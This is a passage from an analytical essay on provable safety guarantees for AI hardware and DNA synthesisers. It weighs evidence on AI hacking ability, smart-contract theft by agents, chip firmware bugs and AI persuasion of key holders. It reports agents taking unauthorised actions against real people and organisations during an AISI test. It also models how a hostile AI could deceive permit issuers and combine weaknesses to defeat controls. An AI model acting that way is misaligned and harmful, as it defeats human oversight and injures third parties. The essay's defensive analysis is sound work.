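B: nothing the machine makes ever causes harm.

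Specification A describes a program that compares text with a list. Engineers could define precisely what counts as a match and prove that the program implements that definition, much as they have done for more complicated software. To extend the proof to the physical machine, they would also have to show that the machine makes only what the program has approved and that nobody can replace the list. These are familiar problems of hardware, signatures and update keys, and they are difficult but well defined.

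A proof of specification A does not establish specification B, because B requires a prediction about living things and about everyone who might handle the product. The list covers only dangers that somebody has already recognised, and it does not cover what people later do with products that the machine correctly approved.

Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens is close to A, and Manheim was right to defend it. But Dalrymple and colleagues discuss keeping the risk of harmful applications below a set limit, which is much closer to B. Dickson's objection that this would require simulating human bodies is a strong one against that version, and so is the remark in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

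Ammann proposes looking for a property between the two, a rule broad enough to exclude every danger of a certain kind even if it also blocks some harmless orders. She admits that her candidate would rule out some helpful medical treatments and that the wider system she imagines is beyond current abilities. The approach is logically sound, since a rule that excludes too much can still be safe. However, the claim that the rule excludes every danger of that kind would be a scientific hypothesis, which biologists would have to test. A manufacturer who has proved A should say exactly that and not advertise a "provably safe" synthesiser.

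### Whether anyone can specify harm

Another problem with Specification B is that people disagree about what harm is. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or defining harm separately for each application.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims a stronger result, that no specification of harm can be complete. Let O be the true answer to whether an act is harmful and I the answer that the specification gives. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the true answer is beforehand, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that for any ambiguous concept outside the system,

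I(O; I) < H(O)

If half of all acts are harmful, H(O) is 1 bit. A specification that correctly classifies 90 per cent of harmful acts and 90 per cent of harmless ones then supplies about 0.53 bits, roughly half the information needed to determine whether an act is harmful.

The inequality adds little to Young's assumptions. By definition, I(O; I) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty that remains once the specification's output is known, so the theorem holds exactly when some uncertainty remains. Young assumes this by calling harm ambiguous and external. Uncertainty beforehand is not enough. A coin toss, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit, but a camera can record the result perfectly.

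More importantly, a specification can be incomplete and still safe. A rule that forbids every harmful act and a few harmless ones loses information, but it never permits harm. A machine that refuses everything provides no information about which acts are harmful, but it causes no harm by acting. Safety depends on whether a specification's mistakes permit harmful acts or forbid harmless ones, and Young's measure doesn't distinguish between the two. The result is a good warning to anyone who hopes to write down human values in full, but it is not an objection to the braking formula or to specification A.

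Young more usefully suggests that engineers build physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that work whatever commands the software sends, instead of specifying everything the machine should do. A circuit breaker, for example, trips when the current is too high, and no argument can prevent it. Young presents this as ongoing, conceptual work and has not yet tested it on real machines.

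The stopping vehicle shows why the idea is attractive. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a mechanical governor that limited the vehicle to 10 m/s would cut the safe distance on the wet road from 85 metres to 23. The vehicle could keep its 45-metre rule and its wrong estimate of b, and still stop in time. The governor would also protect people from many mistakes nobody had thought to specify, because a slow vehicle does less damage whatever it hits. The brakes would still have to work, and someone would still have to show that an attacker cannot remove the governor.

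Physical limits are much less helpful when the danger lies in information. Limits on a DNA synthesiser's speed or force would not separate dangerous orders from harmless ones. A fuse on the power supply of a data centre full of accelerators would put a firm ceiling on total computation, which might be enough to enforce a crude treaty limit. But below that ceiling, the fuse would work the same way whether the chips were training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather.

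## What a capable AI attacker changes

A fuse or a correct proof limits an attacker no matter how capable the attacker is. Other parts of a provable contract become weaker as attackers become more capable. People carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, often after months of work, but the 2023 proposal was about AI attackers. By late 2026 there was enough evidence about AI systems to estimate which parts of a contract they threaten most.

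### Measurements of AI hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 95 exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on the expert-level exercises of 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI also estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, and works out the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then did much better than the trend predicted. Between them they failed only one of the six exercises that take experts more than eight hours, and GPT-5.5 solved that one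 once AISI removed a cap on how much text it could process. The exercises are now too short to measure such models properly.

In a longer test, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It also beat a second network, which no model had beaten before, in three of ten attempts. These networks had no active defences, and AISI gave the models access to part of them at the start, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

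OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announces that GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

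The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test Astra, was more cautious. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none in the most difficult group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two companies used different targets, so both may be right, but the only reported successes against hardened systems come from OpenAI, which developed Astra.

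The attacker may also be the AI itself, acting without instructions from anyone. AISI, a government institute that tests for such behaviour, ran one security exercise 122 times with several models. It found that in ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted hardware to prevent this kind of behaviour.

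### AI agents against smart contracts

Researchers can measure attacks on smart contracts precisely, because they can copy a blockchain from just before a theft and count how much simulated money an agent takes. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a research programme run with Anthropic, collected 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. To exclude cases the models might have read about in training, they looked separately at 34 contracts robbed after the training data ended. Three models together robbed 19 of these, taking up to $4.6 million in simulated money, 92 per cent of it from two contracts.

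Two models then searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and each found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running the cheaper model on all the contracts cost $3,476, so a thief would have made a $218 profit. Four days after the discovery, a real thief independently exploited one of the flaws.

Later results vary widely. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71 per cent at exploiting flaws from past audits, more than double the score of a model released about six months earlier. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested five agents on 22 thefts that occurred after the models' release. The agents failed in all 110 cases, although the best detector recognised 65 per cent of the flaws.

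Much of the difference comes from how much help the agents received. Peng and colleagues' agents had to fetch the blockchain's data and prepare the necessary tokens without hints. Xiao and colleagues gave each agent a starting balance of a million units of currency and up to eight attempts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, told agents which function was faulty and what kind of fault it had. With that help, GPT-5.5 scored 43.7 per cent for exploitation, at a cost of $2.39 per contract. That score measures the ability to exploit a known flaw, but a real attacker would also have to find the flaw. The complete failure in Peng and colleagues' test is also weak evidence about today's best systems, because all the models they tested date from February 2026 or earlier.

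### Flaws in chips and verified programs

There is much less public evidence about AI and hardware. The best is from *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to examine three open-source designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip that checks firmware at start-up and signs attestation reports. One design, Caliptra, is for data-centre chips, so a licensed accelerator could plausibly contain it.

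MacDonald and colleagues gave the agents each project's threat model and design conventions. Some agents looked for flaws, others tried to refute their findings, and another tried to reproduce the surviving flaws in the project's own test system. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs, although some may be the same bug found in repeated scans. Five were in the register-transfer-level description of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip. The scan that found them covered 23,500 lines and cost $146. A flaw at this level is especially serious because every chip made from the design will contain it.

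However, "security-relevant" is a broad category that includes missing precautions against physical attack. Nobody used the findings to attack a real chip. When several maintainers judged the same 56 findings about Caliptra's firmware, they agreed only about half the time, largely because one gave more weight to whether a flaw was exploitable by itself.

The evidence is even more limited for side channels. *ProcReverser* (2026) describes a team of agents that reverse-engineers a processor from the outside, and it cites other recent work on agents that search for side-channel leaks. But there is little public evidence that AI can find a hardware weakness as important as Spectre or row-hammer.

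Verified programs have held up better against attacks on the parts that the proofs cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt, made with heavy use of Claude, to break a compression program written in Lean. In 105 million test runs, it found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two bugs, both outside the scope of the proofs.

### Where intelligence helps an attacker

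| What the guarantee relies on | How much intelligence helps the attacker |
|---|---|
| A correct proof | not at all |
| A hard mathematical problem | only if it produces new mathematics |
| An assumption that the designers left out or got wrong | a great deal |
| Keeping attackers away from the hardware | only through people, robots or money |
| The judgement and honesty of key holders | a great deal |

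Cryptography is less vulnerable to AI than most of the accelerator's other parts. Even with a million times the computing power of the machine in the earlier example, an attacker would need ten million years to try every 128-bit key. A new mathematical method could suddenly remove that protection, as happened to SIKE, but a model's success in hacking exercises is weak evidence that it can find one, because most of those exercises involve cryptography that somebody has used incorrectly.

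Greater ability helps an attacker most directly in finding omitted assumptions. MacDonald and colleagues measured this with 34 bugs in Caliptra's firmware that its developers had fixed after the models' training ended. With the same instructions and tools, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 10 of them and the stronger Gemini 4 Argon found 17. Many bugs of this type involve no obvious programming error. In one earlier case, Caliptra carried out certain commands without checking whether the sender was authorised to give them. An agent can recognise such a flaw only by working out what the designers had taken for granted.

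Physical attacks require someone who has the chip. An AI cannot attach an interposer to a memory module, but it can explain to a less skilled person how to do it, find weak points in the published design and analyse the measurements. It can also pay people, if it has money. The $218 from Xiao and colleagues' experiment would not pay for much, but the equipment for the memory-bus attacks of 2025 cost less than $1,000. The owner of the licensed accelerator already has the chip and may lack only expertise, which AI makes easier to get.

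### Persuading the people who hold keys

About 31 per cent of security breaches start with a software flaw, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026). Even perfect software would therefore leave attackers many other ways in, including through the people allowed to change a contract or sign its permits.

In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received a generic message, 12 per cent clicked on its link. When an AI system researched each person and wrote a tailored message, 54 per cent clicked, the same share as for messages written by human experts. Because the AI worked without the experts, an attacker could use it to target far more people.

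Suppose that four of seven key holders must sign a change, and that an attacker can deceive each one independently with probability q. The chance of deceiving enough of them is

P(at least 4 of 7) = Σₖ₌₄⁷ C(7, k) qᵏ (1 − q)⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of seven. With q = 12 per cent, this is about 0.5 per cent. With q = 54 per cent, it is about 59 per cent. Clicking on a link is a much smaller mistake than signing a harmful change, and trained key holders should be more careful than volunteers, so these are not predictions. They do show how quickly a threshold loses its value when every member becomes easier to deceive. The Bybit theft was worse than this calculation allows for, because one altered website deceived all the signers at once.

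Conversation gives an attacker more chances than a single email. In a study AISI published in *Science* in December 2025, almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with 19 conversational AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it considerably more effective, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate. The study is better evidence that developers can train models to persuade than that a key holder would give in, because changing someone's opinion on a political question is very different from getting a security officer to break a rule.

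Fixed limits on what a device will sign, and delays before a change takes effect, don't depend on every key holder being hard to fool.

### Five assumptions, one of them under attack

Suppose that a guarantee relies on five independent assumptions and that each has a 99 per cent chance of holding. The chance that they all hold is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

or about 95 per cent. This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of accidents, but an attacker will concentrate on the weakest assumption. If that lowers its chance of holding to 50 per cent, the guarantee as a whole holds with probability

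0.5 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.480

If engineers then made the other four assumptions certain, the combined probability would rise only to 50 per cent. Further proofs about the permit circuit would add almost nothing if a hostile AI had an even chance of deceiving the permit issuer. Improving the issuer's procedures instead, until they held with 90 per cent probability, would raise the combined probability to about 86 per cent.

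The assumptions may not be independent either. One AI system can examine the circuit, the firmware, the signing server and the staff together, and combine small weaknesses that separate teams of specialists would each dismiss. Astra's attacks on the browser and the operating system each combined several flaws.

### A million devices

Even a tiny chance of failure becomes important when there are many devices. If each of a million accelerators has a one-in-a-million chance each year that somebody extracts its key, and the extractions are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is

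1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 per cent

Over five years it exceeds 99 per cent. The consequences depend on whether the devices share a secret.

| Yearly chance of extraction from each device | Average number of devices compromised with unique keys | Chance of compromising the whole fleet with one shared secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | almost 100% |

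With unique keys, a hundredfold improvement in attack methods raises the average loss from one device to 100, which is only 0.01 per cent of the fleet. Even the original rate is unacceptable if the devices share a secret, because breaking one exposes the secret they all use. Caliptra takes the safer approach by deriving its attestation keys from a secret unique to each device.

Unique keys help less if the attacker finds a flaw common to all the chips. It is then more useful to separate the cost F of discovering the attack from the cost c of repeating it on each of n devices:

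total cost = F + n × c

Suppose that discovering a physical attack costs $100 million and that carrying it out takes $10,000 of laboratory work per chip. Unlocking 10,000 chips then costs $200 million. If AI reduces the cost of discovery to $1 million, the total falls by about half, to $101 million. But if the flaw is in software and costs $10 per chip to exploit, the same reduction cuts the total from about $100 million to $1.1 million.

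The figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases is real. AI lowers F much more readily than it lowers the cost of skilled work on each chip. Designers should therefore make sure that every chip requires its own physical attack. A shared secret removes this protection by making n equal to one. Designers should also be especially careful with firmware, where one discovery can unlock the whole fleet.

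### Networks that tolerate captured devices

Since some devices will probably be compromised, Tegmark and Omohundro ask for networks that keep working when this happens. Computer scientists already have strong results for one part of the problem. In 1988 Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer studied networks that may delay messages for unpredictable periods. They proved that n devices can be sure of agreeing on a record despite f hostile ones only if

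n ≥ 3f + 1

This theorem, unlike von Neumann's work on unreliable parts, holds even when the attacker chooses which devices fail and what they do. A network of 100 monitoring devices can tolerate 33 captured ones.

The figure of 33 applies to an attacker who has to capture devices one at a time. If all 100 run the same firmware, one flaw may let the attacker capture all of them. Using different designs helps, but three equally common designs are not enough, because a flaw in one would give the attacker a third of the devices. With four, a flaw in one would give the attacker only a quarter, and the other devices could still agree. MacDonald and colleagues' results suggest that the designs should also come from separate codebases, since one AI system found flaws in three different projects without any changes to its program.

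Agreement among the honest devices doesn't stop a captured device from doing harm by itself. The network might correctly record that a DNA synthesiser has stopped obeying its rules, but the machine could still make a dangerous sequence. With a million synthesisers, the relevant risk would be the 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. Losing a single accelerator matters less, because one captured chip adds very little to a forbidden training run that needs 10,000. A regulator could therefore accept a few losses if it detected them before they accumulated. If attackers unlocked 100 chips a year and inspectors found each one after three months on average, about 25 would be in use at any time.

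### Does defence gain more than attack?

The most optimistic argument for defenders is that a proof excludes every bug of a certain kind, including those that no scan would find. Testing can keep finding bugs without showing that none remain, and an attacker needs only one exploitable bug that the defenders missed. MacDonald and colleagues scanned the same firmware five times with the same model and found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. A sixth scan would probably have found more. The stronger model still missed half of the 34 known bugs.

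Proofs are also getting easier to produce for developers without the resources behind projects such as AlphaProof Code. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents studied three existing codebases, wrote specifications and proved more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems with almost no human labour. They also found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Developers can make verification easier by designing their code for it. Lean's developers describe how Microsoft rewrote its main cryptographic library in Rust, which a tool can translate into Lean for verification. The engineers did not have to write in a restricted style.

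Defenders have another advantage before a chip is manufactured, because they have the full design and can still change it. Three root-of-trust projects already run MacDonald and colleagues' agents on proposed changes, and the agents examined more than 800 changes in four months. An outsider who later examines the finished chip has less information, and the easiest bugs may already be gone.

Sceptics can accept all this and still expect AI to help attackers more. Making proofs easier to produce does not correct a wrong assumption, and AI is good at finding wrong assumptions. Category Labs, which is verifying the Monad blockchain, acknowledges that a proof about a design can miss errors where the implementation departs from that design. Agents are also better at exploiting contracts than at patching them. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 43.7 per cent for exploiting and 23.4 per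 cent for patching. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped the original attack in 98.9 per cent of cases, but only 1.1 per cent of the patches did so while letting legitimate transactions through. The rest of the successful blocks met the security requirement at the loss of normal use, much like the accelerator that satisfies every safety clause by never computing.

Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly defenders can replace what is broken. After Trail of Bits reported the text-slicing flaw in Lean, the developers merged a first fix in about three hours and finished the repair in five days. Smart contracts are harder to repair. Of the 541 robbed contracts in Huang and colleagues' collection, only 153 were designed to let their owners replace the code. Flaws in a chip's wiring last longest. Petrie and Aarne expect new accelerators to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to build and phase in.

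AI companies can give defenders a head start by restricting access to their strongest models. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to approved testers, and in OpenAI's own tests the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to get around the restrictions. But AISI found that recent open models, which anyone can download and modify, match the hacking ability of closed models released only four to seven months earlier. Defenders can scan and repair most actively maintained software in that time, but replacing a generation of chips takes far longer.

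If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held for 3.7 years, models could complete tasks about 700 times as long before the new accelerators had displaced the old ones. AISI warns that its trend is not a forecast, and an exponential curve fitted to a few models is a poor guide to the 2030s. Even so, a designer who plans only for the attackers of 2026 will probably misjudge the attackers the chip faces in service.

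Defenders therefore seem likely to gain more in software with a clear specification and an owner who keeps it up to date. Attackers have the advantage with old chips, abandoned contracts and organisations that approve requests by email. In principle, new hardware could move accelerators from the second group to the first, but if owners replaced a fifth of the original chips each year, 60 per cent would still be running after two years. An owner who wanted to avoid permits would keep the old chips longest.
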